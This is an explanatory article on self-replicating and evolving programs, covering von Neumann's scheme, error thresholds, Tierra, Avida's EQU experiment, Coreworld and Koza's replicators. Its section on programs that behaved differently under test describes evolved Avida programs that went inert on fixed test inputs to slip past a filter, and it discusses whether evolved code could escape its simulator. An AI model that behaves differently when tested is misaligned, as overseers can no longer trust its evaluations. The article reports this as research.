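# Self-replicating programs that evolve without a human author: what has been shown and how far it could go

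## What it means for a program to copy itself and to evolve

A self-replicating program is one that, when run, produces a copy of itself that can do the same. If the copies sometimes differ from the original, and some versions leave more copies than others, a population of these programs changes over generations much as a population of bacteria does. Researchers have run such populations on computers since the 1950s, mostly within artificial life, the field that tries to reproduce the processes of life in software and other artificial media. These experiments have produced some programs that no person wrote.

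"Without a human author" can mean several things. In Tierra, an experiment from around 1990, a biologist wrote the first replicator by hand, and only its descendants lack an author. In other experiments, the first replicator arose in random code, so it has no author either. A language model may write a program that no person has edited, but people built and trained the model. In all of these cases, somebody designed the real or simulated machine that ran the programs, and that design determined much of what could happen.

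### Copying the text and copying the machine

The simplest program that reproduces its own text is a quine, which takes no input and prints itself. Here is one in the language Python:

`a='a=%r;print(a%%a)';print(a%a)`

The first half stores a template under the name a. The template is the text of the program, with %r marking the gap where the template itself belongs. The second half fills the gap with the template and prints the result, which is the original line (the doubled percent sign is printed as a single one). So the program uses the template twice, as the pattern and as the text pasted into it. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that programmers can write a self-printing program in any language capable of general computation.

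A quine does not fully replicate itself, because it only produces text, which a person or another program must then save and run. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) say in *Self-replication and Computational Universality* that a quine produces a description of the copying mechanism without replicating the mechanism.

The classic scheme for copying both comes from the mathematician John von Neumann (1966), in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, a book that Arthur Burks put together after von Neumann's death from lectures of 1949 and a later manuscript. Von Neumann started from a puzzle. A machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, since it has to hold a full description of the product and the means of building it as well. By that logic complexity should drain away from one generation of machines to the next, and in living things it evidently does not. Write φ(X) for a description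 of some machine X, in the form of a long chain of simple parts. The scheme then needs three components:

- A, a builder, which takes φ(X) and assembles X from parts lying around, using up the description as it goes.
- B, a copier, which takes φ(X) and turns out two copies of it.
- C, a controller, which has B copy the description, has A build X from one of the copies, ties the other copy to X, and cuts the pair loose.

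Nothing in the design of A, B and C depends on what X is, so X can be A + B + C. Given their own description, the three produce another A + B + C with φ(A + B + C) attached. In von Neumann's account, the parent ends up without a description, but Burks noted that a third copy fixes this. The scheme works because A interprets the description, while B copies it without interpreting it. The description therefore never has to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on. Cells also both interpret and copy DNA, though von Neumann gave his lectures a few years before anyone knew its structure.

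The scheme also allows for evolution. The machine can include extra machinery D, which can do anything, as long as φ describes it too. A random change to φ's description of D produces an offspring with a slightly different D, which it passes on to its own offspring. A random change to the description of A, B or C usually makes the offspring sterile. Von Neumann wanted the definition of self-reproduction to include heritable mutation so that it would exclude growing crystals, which also make more of themselves.

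Doubrovinski (2026), in *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, turns this idea into a test. An object's code is the part whose changes its offspring inherit, and its machine is the part built anew from the code in each offspring. If an object reproduces itself, removing its machine should stop the copying. In a grid of cells where any 0 next to a 1 becomes a 1, the 1s spread without limit, but the spreading comes entirely from the grid's rule, and a 1 has no machine to remove.

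Programs can copy themselves more easily than von Neumann's machines can. He considered a machine that inspects itself and copies what it finds, but decided against it because a body with parts connected in every direction is awkward to scan, while a linear chain is easy to copy. A program is already a linear chain of instructions, so it can read them from memory one by one and write them somewhere else, with no separate description. When a program copies itself this way, a mutation anywhere in its text is heritable, including one in the copying routine.

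Computing power alone does not guarantee that a computer will allow self-replication. Cotler and colleagues constructed a row of cells, each updating by a fixed rule from its neighbours, that can carry out any computation but cannot sustain a non-trivial self-replicator. Moving heads do the computing and mark the cells they leave, and a head that runs into another's marks halts at once. No head can pass information to another, so none can set up a second copy of itself.

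### When copying leads to evolution

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals differ, the different types survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring resemble each other in how well they survive and reproduce. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the argument. Applied to programs, the principles require reproduction, heritable variation, and differences in reproductive success. They do not specify DNA or any other mechanism of inheritance, and they do not require scarcity. For example, two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are under natural selection if one divides faster.

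Lewontin's best illustration is a test-tube experiment in which Sol Spiegelman and colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies RNA, and added a single RNA molecule as a template. Copying mistakes produced mutants, some of which copied faster. In the presence of a chemical that interferes with RNA synthesis, the original type doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0. At those rates, the ratio of mutant to original grows about 40,000-fold in an hour, as long as the materials last. The experiment involved no cells or organisms, and the molecules did not even make the enzyme that copied them.

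Lewontin later called the three conditions "necessary as well as sufficient", in a passage quoted in the book chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*. They are sufficient for change, but they don't guarantee that anything complex will evolve. Taylor and Dorin's *From Idea to Reality* describes how Nils Aall Barricelli found this on graph paper before he ran the first computer experiments in artificial evolution in 1953. He filled a strip of squares with whole numbers. At each step a number n copied itself n squares along, in a direction that depended on its sign. If two numbers were due to be copied into the same square, the rules put a different number there, which served as the mutation. All three conditions were met, and the population adapted until it settled down. But the numbers, Barricelli wrote, "will never become anything more complex than plain numbers". He got further by changing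 the rules so that a number could copy itself only with the help of another number nearby. Clusters of mutually dependent numbers then formed, reproduced as groups, and acquired parasites.

### Evolutionary algorithms

Much of what computer scientists call evolution involves no self-replication. An evolutionary algorithm is a search method in which an outside program copies, varies and selects candidate solutions. Schmidgall and Hays (2021), in *Evolutionary self-replication as a mechanism for producing artificial intelligence*, list the usual steps: generate random candidates, score each against an objective, select by score, vary the selected ones to make a new population, and repeat. A candidate, such as a wing shape, takes no part in its own copying because these algorithms "hard-code reproduction" (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026, *Coevolution of self-replication and function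 in a digital primordial soup*).

When programs copy themselves, those that copy faster or last longer leave more descendants, so selection happens without anyone scoring them. Mutations can change the copying routine, and so improve or break it. Self-replicators are harder to use than evolutionary algorithms because the population may die out, and because without intervention selection favours programs that copy well, which may be no use to the person who started the population.

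The line between the two is less clear than this suggests, as experiments by Schmidgall and Hays show. In one, a row of 32 cells held small neural networks, each of which had to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart. A network that dropped the pole died. At every time step, each surviving network had some chance of being copied, with random changes, into a neighbouring cell if that cell was empty. The networks were never scored. After about 300 networks, one appeared that never dropped the pole, and its descendants soon filled the row. This looks like natural selection, but the networks did not copy themselves. Schmidgall and Hays say openly that a built-in routine copied them. A system can therefore resemble nature in how it selects and an evolutionary algorithm in how it copies.

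### Copying errors

Copy fidelity is the share of a replicator's offspring that are exact copies of it. Suppose a program has L instructions and the copying goes wrong at each of them independently with probability u. The fidelity is then

Q = (1 − u)^L

A program of 80 instructions with one error per 1,000 instructions copied has a fidelity of 0.999 to the power 80, or about 92%. Longer programs and sloppier copying both bring the figure down, slowly at first and then very fast:

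| Errors per instruction copied | 80 instructions | 800 instructions | 8,000 instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.2% | 92.3% | 44.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 92.3% | 44.9% | 0.03% |
| 1 in 100 | 44.8% | 0.03% | effectively 0 |

A program that often miscopies itself can still persist if it copies fast enough. Suppose the original makes σ offspring in the time an average mutant makes one, and a fraction Q of its offspring are exact copies. If σQ is above 1, the original type stays in the population. If σQ is below 1, mutants displace it even though it copies faster than they do, and the information in it is lost. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out this limit, called the error threshold, in 1971 for self-copying molecules. For a program of L instructions, each miscopied with probability u, Q is close to e^(−uL), so the longest program that selection can maintain has about (ln σ)/u instructions.

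At one error per 1,000 instructions copied, a program that copies twice as fast as its mutants can be at most about 690 instructions long, and one that copies ten times as fast can be only about 2,300. Reducing the error rate helps far more than copying faster, because a tenth of the errors allows ten times the length. At one error per 1,000, the 80-instruction program must copy a little over 8% faster than its mutants.

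These figures are rough because the formula treats every mutant as a living competitor that copies less well than the original. If most mutations kill, the mutants do not compete, and the original only has to leave more than one exact copy, on average, before it dies. If many mutations make no difference, the limit is looser still. The threshold poses a problem for early life because a molecule must be long to encode the machinery that repairs copying errors, but without that machinery a long molecule cannot be copied accurately enough to persist. Digital replicators mostly avoid this problem because computers copy almost perfectly by default, and in most experiments the experimenter sets the error rate.

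If the copying error rate is zero, every offspring is identical to its parent, so selection can only change how common the initial types are. Once the fastest copier has displaced the others, evolution stops unless variation arises in some other way, such as when programs overwrite parts of each other.

### Five questions to ask of any case

Who wrote the first replicator? Who does the copying? Where does the variation come from? What selects? And who supplies the machine and its rules? Four systems already described give these answers:

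| | First replicator | Copying | Variation | Selection | Machine and rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann's automaton | designed on paper | the automaton | random changes to the description | left open | von Neumann's list of parts |
| RNA in a test tube | a template the experimenters added | an enzyme they supplied | copying mistakes | speed of copying | the experimenters' mixture |
| Barricelli's first numbers | numbers he wrote in | the rules of the strip | collisions | success in occupying squares | Barricelli |
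| Pole-balancing networks | a small network with random behaviour | a built-in routine | random noise | keeping the pole up | the game and the row of cells |

Every replicator in the table depends on outside help, as does every living thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) notes that genes replicate only with the aid of highly complicated molecular machinery. It compares them to a page on a photocopier, because people care about the page but the photocopier does all the work. Von Neumann's automaton does more for itself than anything else in the table, but it still floats in an unlimited supply of ready-made parts, and he left energy out of the first design. Autonomy is therefore a matter of degree, and it is more useful to establish which jobs a replicator does for itself.

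Cotler and colleagues argue that in systems such as Tierra, the interpreter (the software or chip that carries out a program's instructions) does the constructing. It allocates the memory, decodes the instructions and schedules the runs, while the program only has its description copied. They are right about the constructing, but a program with its own copying loop does contribute to the copying, which stops if the loop is removed unless a neighbour's code does the copying instead. Barricelli's numbers have no such part to remove. Telling these cases apart requires knowing the system's rules and intervening in a run. Doubrovinski proves, for an abstract model of reproduction, that no criterion computed from the observed run alone can distinguish a machine built from its description from one that its surroundings copied.

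The rules can also make self-replication too easy. If a computer has a single instruction that means "copy this program", then a program of one instruction is a self-replicator, and finding one in random code is unsurprising. Von Neumann warned in 1949 that if the elementary parts are too large, "you lose the problem at the moment of defining it". He guessed that a machine built from one or two dozen kinds of simple part would need millions of parts to be able to build its own equal. A self-replicating program can work with only 80 instructions because each instruction relies on a lot of machinery that the program neither contains nor copies.

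## Tierra and Avida, which began from a hand-written program

Around 1990 Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, wrote an 80-instruction program that could only copy itself. He needed something to run while he debugged Tierra, a simulated computer he was building. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes what happened when copies of that program mutated and competed for room. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand anecdotes from the field, Ray had expected to tinker for perhaps years before anything interesting evolved. Instead, parasites and defences against them appeared the first time Tierra ran without crashing.

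Digital organisms are programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete inside a simulated computer. The two well-known systems of this kind are Tierra and Avida, which dates from 1993. Experiments in both normally start from a replicator that a person wrote, so they mostly show what mutation and selection can do with a replicator, not how one might arise.

### A computer designed for mutation

In Ray's analogy, processor time is the programs' energy and memory is their space. Tierra's memory holds 60,000 instructions. Each program occupies a block of it and has its own simulated processor, with four registers (slots holding one number each), a small stack for setting numbers aside, and a pointer to the next instruction. The simulator gives each processor a short turn, one after another. A program can write only to its own block and to a second block requested for its offspring, but it can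 read and run code anywhere nearby.

Ray simulated a computer instead of using a real one directly, partly because ordinary machine code is brittle. Almost none of the possible programs work, and almost any random change breaks one that does. An ordinary jump instruction contains the exact numerical address of its target, so a mutation in the number sends the program to the wrong place. These numbers also make the set of possible instructions enormous. Redcode, the language of the programming game Core War, has about ten operations, but Ray counted around 10^11 different instructions when he included the numbers attached to them.

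Tierra's language has only 32 instructions, with no numbers attached, so a mutation always turns one valid instruction into another. A program that needs the number 4 has to build it by setting a register to zero, flipping the lowest bit to get 1, and doubling twice. Jumps find their destination by matching patterns, which Ray called addressing by template. Two of the 32 instructions do nothing when executed and serve only as markers, written here as 0 and 1. A jump followed by 0001 sends the processor to the nearest occurrence of the opposite pattern, 1110. Ray took the idea from proteins, which find each other by matching shapes rather than by coordinates. He acknowledged in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that he did not know which features of the design mattered, because his first attempt worked.

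His most urgent reason was safety. Programs that evolved in a real computer's machine code might become viruses or worms that were hard to eradicate because their code kept changing. A Tierran program is only data to the real computer, like the text in a word processor's file. It runs only when the simulator reads it, and none of the 32 instructions opens a file, sends a message or touches anything outside the simulated memory. Mutation can rearrange these instructions but cannot add new ones. Ray later extended Tierra to a network of computers, with the programs still inside the simulator. This containment depends on the simulator having no bug that a program could exploit to write outside its memory. That is worth checking, since Lehman and colleagues list many cases in which evolution exploited bugs in simulators, though none in which a program got out of one.

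Programs would soon fill the memory, so once it is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting them from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom. A program moves up a place when it executes an instruction that produces an error, and down a place when it succeeds at either of two instructions that often fail. Either move also depends on the error record of the neighbour it would swap with. The reaper therefore tends to delete faulty programs early, but it also deletes old ones.

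Variation comes from three built-in sources. The simulator flips a random bit in memory about once per 10,000 instructions executed, and flips a bit in a copy about once per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. It also occasionally executes an instruction slightly wrong, for example by adding 2 instead of 1. Counting only the copying errors, the 80-instruction program copies itself without error about 92% to 97% of the time.

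### How the ancestor copies itself

Ray called his hand-written program the ancestor. It works as follows:

1. It searches backwards for the pattern 1111, which marks its beginning, and stores the address.
2. It searches forwards for 1110, which marks its end, and subtracts one address from the other to get its length, 80.
3. It requests an empty block of memory of that length.
4. It calls its copying procedure, which begins with the pattern 1100. The procedure copies one instruction into the new block, reduces a counter by one, moves both addresses along by one, and repeats until the counter reaches zero.
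5. It executes an instruction called divide. The simulator then gives the new block a processor of its own, and the parent can no longer write there.
6. It jumps back to step 3 and makes another copy.

The patterns take up 48 of the 80 instructions. The program executes 839 instructions to make its first copy and 813 to make each later one, because it measures itself only once. Nearly all of these are in the copying loop, which executes ten instructions for each one it copies. After about 400,000 executed instructions, some 375 programs fill the memory and the reaper starts work.

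The program does its own measuring and copying, and the simulator does the rest. Ray showed how separable the program's parts are by cutting the ancestor into two overlapping programs, of 46 and 64 instructions. Each could reproduce only when the other was present.

### Parasites, and what evolved against them

A single flipped bit can produce a parasite. If a mutation changes the third marker of the pattern 1100 at the start of the copying procedure, the pattern becomes 1110, which is also the pattern for the end of the program. A program born with this mutation finds the false end first, calculates its length as 45, and produces an offspring that contains only the first 45 instructions. This offspring has no copying procedure and cannot reproduce alone. Near a complete program, it can:

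1. The parasite measures itself, gets 45, and obtains an empty block of that length.
2. It calls a copying procedure by its pattern. The parasite's own code contains no match, so the simulator searches outwards, usually up to 200 to 400 instructions away, and finds the pattern in a neighbour.
3. The parasite's processor starts to run the neighbour's copying procedure. The procedure copies whatever the registers point to, and the parasite's registers hold the parasite's address and length.
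4. When the copy is complete, the processor returns to the parasite's code, which executes divide and begins again.

The parasite doesn't disturb the host's own processor, so it harms the host only by competing with it. Because the parasite has much less to copy, it outcompetes the host wherever the rules favour small programs. But when hosts become scarce, most parasites have no copying procedure within range. Their calls fail, the errors move them up the reaper's queue, and the hosts recover. The two populations rise and fall in cycles, as predators and prey do.

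Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions executed in a run, which took less than half an hour on Ray's laptop. More types evolved over about a billion instructions. Some hosts 79 instructions long resisted the parasites. When Ray placed a 45-instruction parasite between two of these hosts, it reproduced a little and then died out. The same parasite coexisted indefinitely with the ancestor. Parasites 51 instructions long occasionally invaded populations of resistant hosts. Ray tested 15 different parasites of that length against a resistant host, and only one could persist.

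Other hosts, called hyper-parasites, exploited the parasites in turn. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying procedure, the procedure jumps into the hyper-parasite's own reproduction loop instead of returning to the parasite. The loop measures the hyper-parasite and overwrites the registers of the parasite's processor with the hyper-parasite's address and length. From then on, the parasite's processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite. The example Ray analysed was 80 instructions long and differed from the ancestor in 19 of them.

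Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct, leaving populations of close relatives. In these populations, programs of 61 instructions evolved that could reproduce only in groups. When such a program goes back to measure itself, it jumps to a pattern at the end of a program. This works only if a similar program sits just before it in memory, so that the processor runs off the end of that neighbour and reaches its own beginning. Cheaters of 27 instructions then appeared between such neighbours and captured the processor as it passed.

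Parasites also changed how the population evolved. Ray turned mutation off and started one population with 20 sizes of host. After 30 million instructions, only the eight smallest sizes remained. When he added one type of parasite, 16 sizes remained, including the parasite. Parasites also copy code inaccurately and move pieces of it between programs. Ray found that once they were present, evolution continued even without the built-in mutations.

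Nobody designed or scored any of these programs. But Ray chose to let programs run each other's code, and every type of exploitation in Tierra depends on that choice.

### Shorter programs and longer ones

Ray also set the rule for dividing processor time, which largely decided whether programs shrank or grew. If every program gets turns of the same length, small programs have an advantage because they have less to copy. Under selection for small size, the programs in each run shrank until they reached a limit, which was 22 instructions in the lowest case and 27 or 30 in other runs. The 22-instruction program still copies itself without help. It executes 146 instructions to do so, while the ancestor executes 839, so it is 5.75 times as efficient. This optimization took as few as 300 million executed instructions.

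When a program's turn is proportional to its length, size alone brings no advantage either way. In these runs, programs stayed around 80 instructions long until between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions had been executed. Within another one or two million, programs of about 400 to 800 instructions took over. Two such populations later died out, soon after their most common programs had reached 700 to 1,400 instructions. Ray suggested that their genomes had "melted" because he had not lowered the mutation rate as they grew. The error threshold predicts this. At one error per 1,000 instructions copied, a program of 1,400 instructions makes an exact copy only about a quarter of the time.

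At the end of a run of 15 billion instructions, one evolved program was only 36 instructions long. Its loop copied three instructions on each pass instead of the ancestor's one, which saved most of the work of testing the counter and jumping back. Programmers call this technique unrolling the loop. The program also exploited the rule for allotting processor time. In that run, the length of a program's turn depended on the size of its memory block, so by requesting space for 72 instructions, twice what it needed, the program doubled its processor time. Ray wrote that a human would be unlikely to write code in this style.

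Ray concluded that it is "rather easy to create life", which he defined as self-replication together with open-ended evolution. Tierra's programs clearly self-replicate, but their evolution eventually stalls. The results support the narrower conclusion that a simple hand-written replicator can have descendants that are more efficient and replicate in ways its author did not plan.

### Avida's rewards for computation

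The programs in Tierra only reproduce and exploit one another. The physicist Chris Adami, his student Charles Ofria and others built Avida, in which programs can also earn processor time by solving problems. Avida's programming language has 26 instructions. In a typical experiment, 3,600 programs occupy the cells of a grid, and each new program replaces whichever program was in its cell. Each program has its own memory, which others normally cannot read or run, so parasites like Tierra's do not arise in the standard set-up.

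*Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators* (LaBar, Hintze and Adami, 2015) breaks self-copying in Avida into four steps. The program requests memory for its offspring, then moves a read marker and a write marker a program's length apart. It repeatedly executes a copy instruction, which copies one instruction and advances both markers, and then it divides. Mutations can change this routine. Lehman and colleagues recount a study in which some populations evolved programs about twice as long as the 50-instruction ancestor. A mutation had put a second copy instruction into the loop, so the loop checked for the end of the program only after copying every second instruction. If the program had an odd number of instructions, the loop missed the end and copied the whole program again.

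A program gets extra processor time if it correctly computes any of nine logic functions. It reads in strings of 32 ones and zeros, combines them, and outputs a result, which must be correct at all 32 positions. The only logical operation in the language is NAND, which gives 0 where both inputs are 1 and gives 1 everywhere else. The hardest of the nine functions is EQU, which gives 1 wherever the inputs are equal. For the inputs 1100 and 1010, NAND gives 0111 and EQU gives 1001. A program needs at least five NAND operations to compute EQU, along with the instructions that fetch, store and output the data.

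The reward doubles with each NAND operation that a function requires:

| Functions | Minimum NAND operations | Processor speed multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, OR_N | 2 | 4 |
| OR, AND_N | 3 | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

A program earns the reward for each function only once, but the rewards are multiplied together. A program that performs all nine functions gets about 33 million (2^25) times as much processor time as an equally long program that performs none, so selection for these functions is extremely strong.

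### The EQU experiment

The biologist Richard Lenski and the Avida team used this system to study how evolution can produce a feature that works only when many parts are in place. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, *Nature*, 2003) reports on 50 populations that evolved under identical conditions. Each began with 3,600 copies of a hand-written program of 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 were filler. This ancestor could not perform any logic function. Each instruction had a 0.25% chance of being replaced when it was copied, and each copy of the program also had a 5% chance of an insertion and a 5% chance of a deletion, which implies that about 80% of the ancestor's copies had no errors. Each run lasted almost 16,000 of the ancestor's generations.

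Lenski and colleagues then changed which functions earned a reward:

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row tried an average of about 21.5 million different programs each, against 12.2 million where all nine functions earned rewards, so a lack of attempts doesn't explain their failure. There are about 5.6 × 10^70 possible programs of 50 instructions, so random trial has almost no chance of finding EQU in one go. Rewards for simpler functions preserved pieces of code that later became parts of EQU. No particular simpler function was necessary, since some populations evolved EQU under each of the 36 combinations in the middle row.

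The team traced one successful lineage mutation by mutation. Counting only steps where an offspring differed from its parent, EQU appeared at the 111th. Of those steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 left it unchanged and 18 lowered it. The step just before EQU destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. When the team reversed that mutation in the first program to perform EQU, the program could no longer perform it, so a mutation that was harmful when it occurred had become essential one step later. That program had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed its ability to perform EQU.

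Rewarding the intermediate steps could be seen as rigging the experiment. Lenski and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediates, and that the control shows what happens without them. This works as a defence of Darwin. No human wrote the code for EQU, and the 23 solutions were all different. But the result also depended on people, who chose the nine functions and the reward for each, and gave EQU the largest reward.

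Ofria later repeated the experiment with a limited supply of the input numbers, so that the reward for each function fell as more programs used it. All the populations evolved EQU, in about a fifth of the time, according to a report in Discover (2005). Ofria suspected that the change helped because it let several types of program coexist, whereas one type had previously taken over.

### Does the author of the ancestor matter?

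Programs in Tierra and Avida may evolve so well only because skilled people wrote their ancestors. LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, tested this with ancestors that nobody wrote. They searched three billion random Avida programs and found 170 that could copy themselves and whose offspring could too.

LaBar and colleagues first tested whether these replicators could evolve to copy themselves faster. Each replicator founded ten populations of 3,600, which evolved for 1,000 generations with no rewards for logic. Fitness more than doubled for most replicators. It did not for about 3%, which they called evolutionarily sterile, even if their fitness had improved slightly.

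The second test used the 58 replicators that were 15 instructions long, in an environment that rewarded all nine logic functions. Each replicator founded ten populations of 10,000, which evolved for 10,000 generations. All 58 evolved at least one function in at least one population, and most evolved several. The standard hand-written ancestor of the same length did worst. Only one of its ten populations evolved any functions, and that one evolved two.

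So evolvability in Avida does not depend on a human having written the ancestor. LaBar and colleagues also concluded that random replicators are better than designed ones at evolving complex functions, but they based this on a single designed program. In the 2003 experiment, descendants of the hand-written ancestor, which had 35 instructions of filler, performed EQU in nearly half the populations, although the conditions were different.

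Many of the random replicators did not copy themselves exactly, even with mutation turned off, because their instructions made the same mistakes every time. LaBar and colleagues called these programs proto-replicators. Their descendants later became accurate copiers. A setting that gave offspring more memory than they needed may have caused some of the inaccuracy. In the follow-up study, the team fixed the length at 15 instructions and found that 22 of 75 random replicators copied themselves exactly.

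The follow-up also traced how each of the 75 worked. Sixty-two belonged to one class, whose members usually ran through the whole program again for each instruction they copied. Another 12 had a short copying loop near the beginning, and one combined features of both classes. The class that was better at evolving faster copying was worse at evolving new functions. The first replicator can therefore influence what evolves later, even when almost any replicator can evolve.

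Both studies kept the human-designed instruction set, which includes single instructions for allocating memory, copying an instruction and dividing. They tested how much depends on a human writing the ancestor, but not on a human designing the instruction set.

### Programs that behaved differently under test

Lehman and colleagues give Ofria's account of trying to stop Avida's programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He was studying how they cope with high mutation rates, and he wanted to separate robustness to mutation from the advantage of performing rewarded tasks. After every mutation, Avida paused the run, measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. This should have kept replication rates from rising, but they began to climb after staying level at first.

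The test environment always supplied the same input numbers, and programs had evolved that stopped replicating when they received those numbers. They appeared harmless in the test, survived, and replicated faster in the main population. In Ofria's slightly different earlier account, in *Discover*, the programs stopped processing numbers during the test, which would also have let them pass the test.

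The test deleted mutants that were faster on one fixed set of inputs. It spared any mutant that was slow or inert on those inputs but faster on others, so it selected for programs that behaved differently under test. A program could do this without understanding that it was being tested.

Ofria then drew the test inputs at random from the same distribution as those in the main environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose, because programs evolved that performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time. A program that performs a task half the time has a 50% chance of passing the test, and afterwards it still gets the benefit half the time. Ofria finally solved the problem by dropping the separate test, tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the main population, and deleting any program that would have outpaced its ancestors. This is an anecdote, with no count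 of how many populations did this, but the mechanism is simple enough to be credible.

Evading a test inside Avida is very different from escaping Avida. When asked whether the team should work in quarantine, Lenski told Discover that Avida is itself a quarantine, because its organisms exist only in its own language and outside it "they'd drop dead". Ray made the same argument. But Ofria expected harmful computer viruses to evolve eventually in a similar way, and gave that as a reason to study digital organisms now.

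### The five questions for Tierra and Avida

| | Tierra | Avida |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the first replicator? | Ray | The developers, usually Ofria; nobody in the study of 170 random replicators |
| Who does the copying? | The program's own loop, or a neighbour's in the case of parasites, with memory and a new processor from the simulator | The program's own loop, with memory and a new processor from the simulator |
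| Where does variation come from? | Random bit flips, faulty execution, and parasites that move code between programs | Random changes at rates the experimenters set, and programs that miscopy themselves |
| What selects? | Speed of copying, the reaper, and exploitation by other programs, under Ray's rule for sharing processor time | Speed of copying, multiplied by rewards for functions the experimenters chose |
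| Who supplies the machine and its rules? | Ray | Avida's developers |

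## How often a self-copying program turns up by chance or by search

A search through three billion random Avida programs found 170 replicators. A self-copying program can therefore turn up by chance, but the length of the search differs enormously between systems. In Tierra, such a search looks hopeless. In their early-1990s patent, *Process for problem solving using spontaneously emergent self-replicating and self-improving entities*, Koza and Rice put the chance of randomly generating Tierra's 80-instruction ancestor at 1 in 32^80, or about 1 in 10^120.

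That figure is for one particular program, but a search succeeds if it hits any program that copies itself. The shortest replicator that evolved in Tierra has 22 instructions, and the chance of hitting it is about 1 in 10^33. A computer testing a billion programs a second would still need far longer than the age of the universe to find it. The true rate depends on how many replicators the language contains, and the only way to find out is to count them or test a large sample of programs.

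### Coreworld, Koza's Lisp programs and Amoeba

*Core-Evolution* (Rasmussen, Feldberg and colleagues, 1989) described the system later known as Coreworld. Its memory is a ring of 3,584 cells, each holding one of the ten instructions of Redcode, the language of the game Core War. Up to 220 pointers move around the ring and run the instructions they land on. The instruction MOV copies the contents of one cell to another, sometimes with a mutation, and SPL creates another pointer.

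In Redcode, a single instruction can replicate itself. MOV 0, 1 copies itself into the next cell, and the pointer then moves there and runs the copy. Rasmussen and colleagues found traces of this instruction in cores that had been running for some time. Strictly speaking it is a self-replicator, but it only leaves a trail of identical instructions behind one moving pointer, and a mutation usually stops it from copying.

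When the team filled the ring at random, they mostly got simple loops, and pointers stuck on instructions that jump to themselves. In one such run, 212 of the 220 possible pointers were stuck after 435,000 updates. The team got more interesting results when they added MICE, an eight-instruction replicator that Chip Wendell wrote for Core War. Mutations soon broke MICE, and some of its damaged copies became loops that copied a single instruction over and over.

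In a few of these runs, a mixture of MOV and SPL took over much of the memory. The MOVs copied both kinds of instruction, and the SPLs supplied pointers to run them. One run ended up with more than 800 copies of each. The mixture spreads and survives damage, but, as Rasmussen and colleagues acknowledged, it does not make a true copy of itself. Coreworld shows that a self-sustaining mixture can emerge from the remains of a hand-written replicator, which is a weaker result than a replicator emerging from random code.

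In work published in 1994, John Koza, a pioneer of genetic programming (using evolutionary algorithms to breed programs), got replicators from a random start. His programs were nested Lisp expressions that combined three true-or-false inputs using AND, OR and NOT. He added two functions, ADD, which pastes another program into the running one, and EMIT, which does the copying. EMIT takes the top two symbols of the expression beneath it, searches the population for a program that begins with the same two symbols, and copies that whole program. The search starts with the running program, so any program whose EMIT pattern matches its own beginning copies itself.

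EMIT makes self-replication almost a matter of matching two symbols. Koza and Rice then replaced it with weaker functions, in two stages:

- In the second version, one function finds the matching program and another copies it until it reaches a given end pattern. About 1 random program in 38,339 was a self-replicator that met their requirements. With stricter requirements the figure was 1 in 350,000, which rests on a single find.
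- In the third version, a program has to load each symbol into a register, store it, and repeat. The patent shows a replicator of this kind with 36 symbols.

The rates for the second version understate how common replicators were, because Koza and Rice had limited computer memory and screened out replicators that would have multiplied too fast or were awkward to use. But one function still located the entire program to be copied, which Tierra's ancestor does for itself.

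Koza and Rice also wanted the replicators to improve at a task. A program's copies could enter the next generation only when it gave the right answer for a combination of inputs, so a program that was right for six of the eight combinations had twice as many chances to pass on copies as one that was right for three. But they stocked the population for these runs from a pool of 3,000 programs that they had synthesized themselves, modeled on the replicators that had arisen by chance.

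Andrew Pargellis's Amoeba, described in 1996 in *The Spontaneous Generation of Digital "Life"*, used machine-like code similar to Tierra's but with fewer instructions. Pargellis started it with random sequences, and self-replicating programs emerged without a hand-written ancestor. The descendants of these programs then evolved, so Amoeba combined the chance origin of replicators with their evolution, which Coreworld and Koza's experiments had left separate.

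### Counting replicators in Avida

Avida's developers wrote its ancestors by hand because they assumed a random search would never find one. The standard 15-instruction ancestor is one of 26^15 possible programs of that length. In *From Entropy to Information* (2015), Adami and LaBar calculated that a thousand processors, each testing a million programs a second, would need about 50,000 years to find that particular program. But when they tested a billion random programs of the same length, which would take those processors one second, they found 58 replicators.

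*Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm* (C G, LaBar and colleagues, 2017) then replaced sampling with a complete count for the shortest Avida programs. It found no replicators among all possible programs of seven instructions and 914 among all those of eight.

| Length in instructions | Programs tested | Replicators | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | all 12 million | 0 | none |
| 6 | all 309 million | 0 | none |
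| 7 | all 8 billion | 0 | none |
| 8 | all 209 billion | 914 | 1 in 228 million |
| 15 | 1 billion at random | 58 | 1 in 17 million |
| 30 | 1 billion at random | 106 | 1 in 9 million |
| 100 | 300 million at random | 17 | 1 in 18 million |

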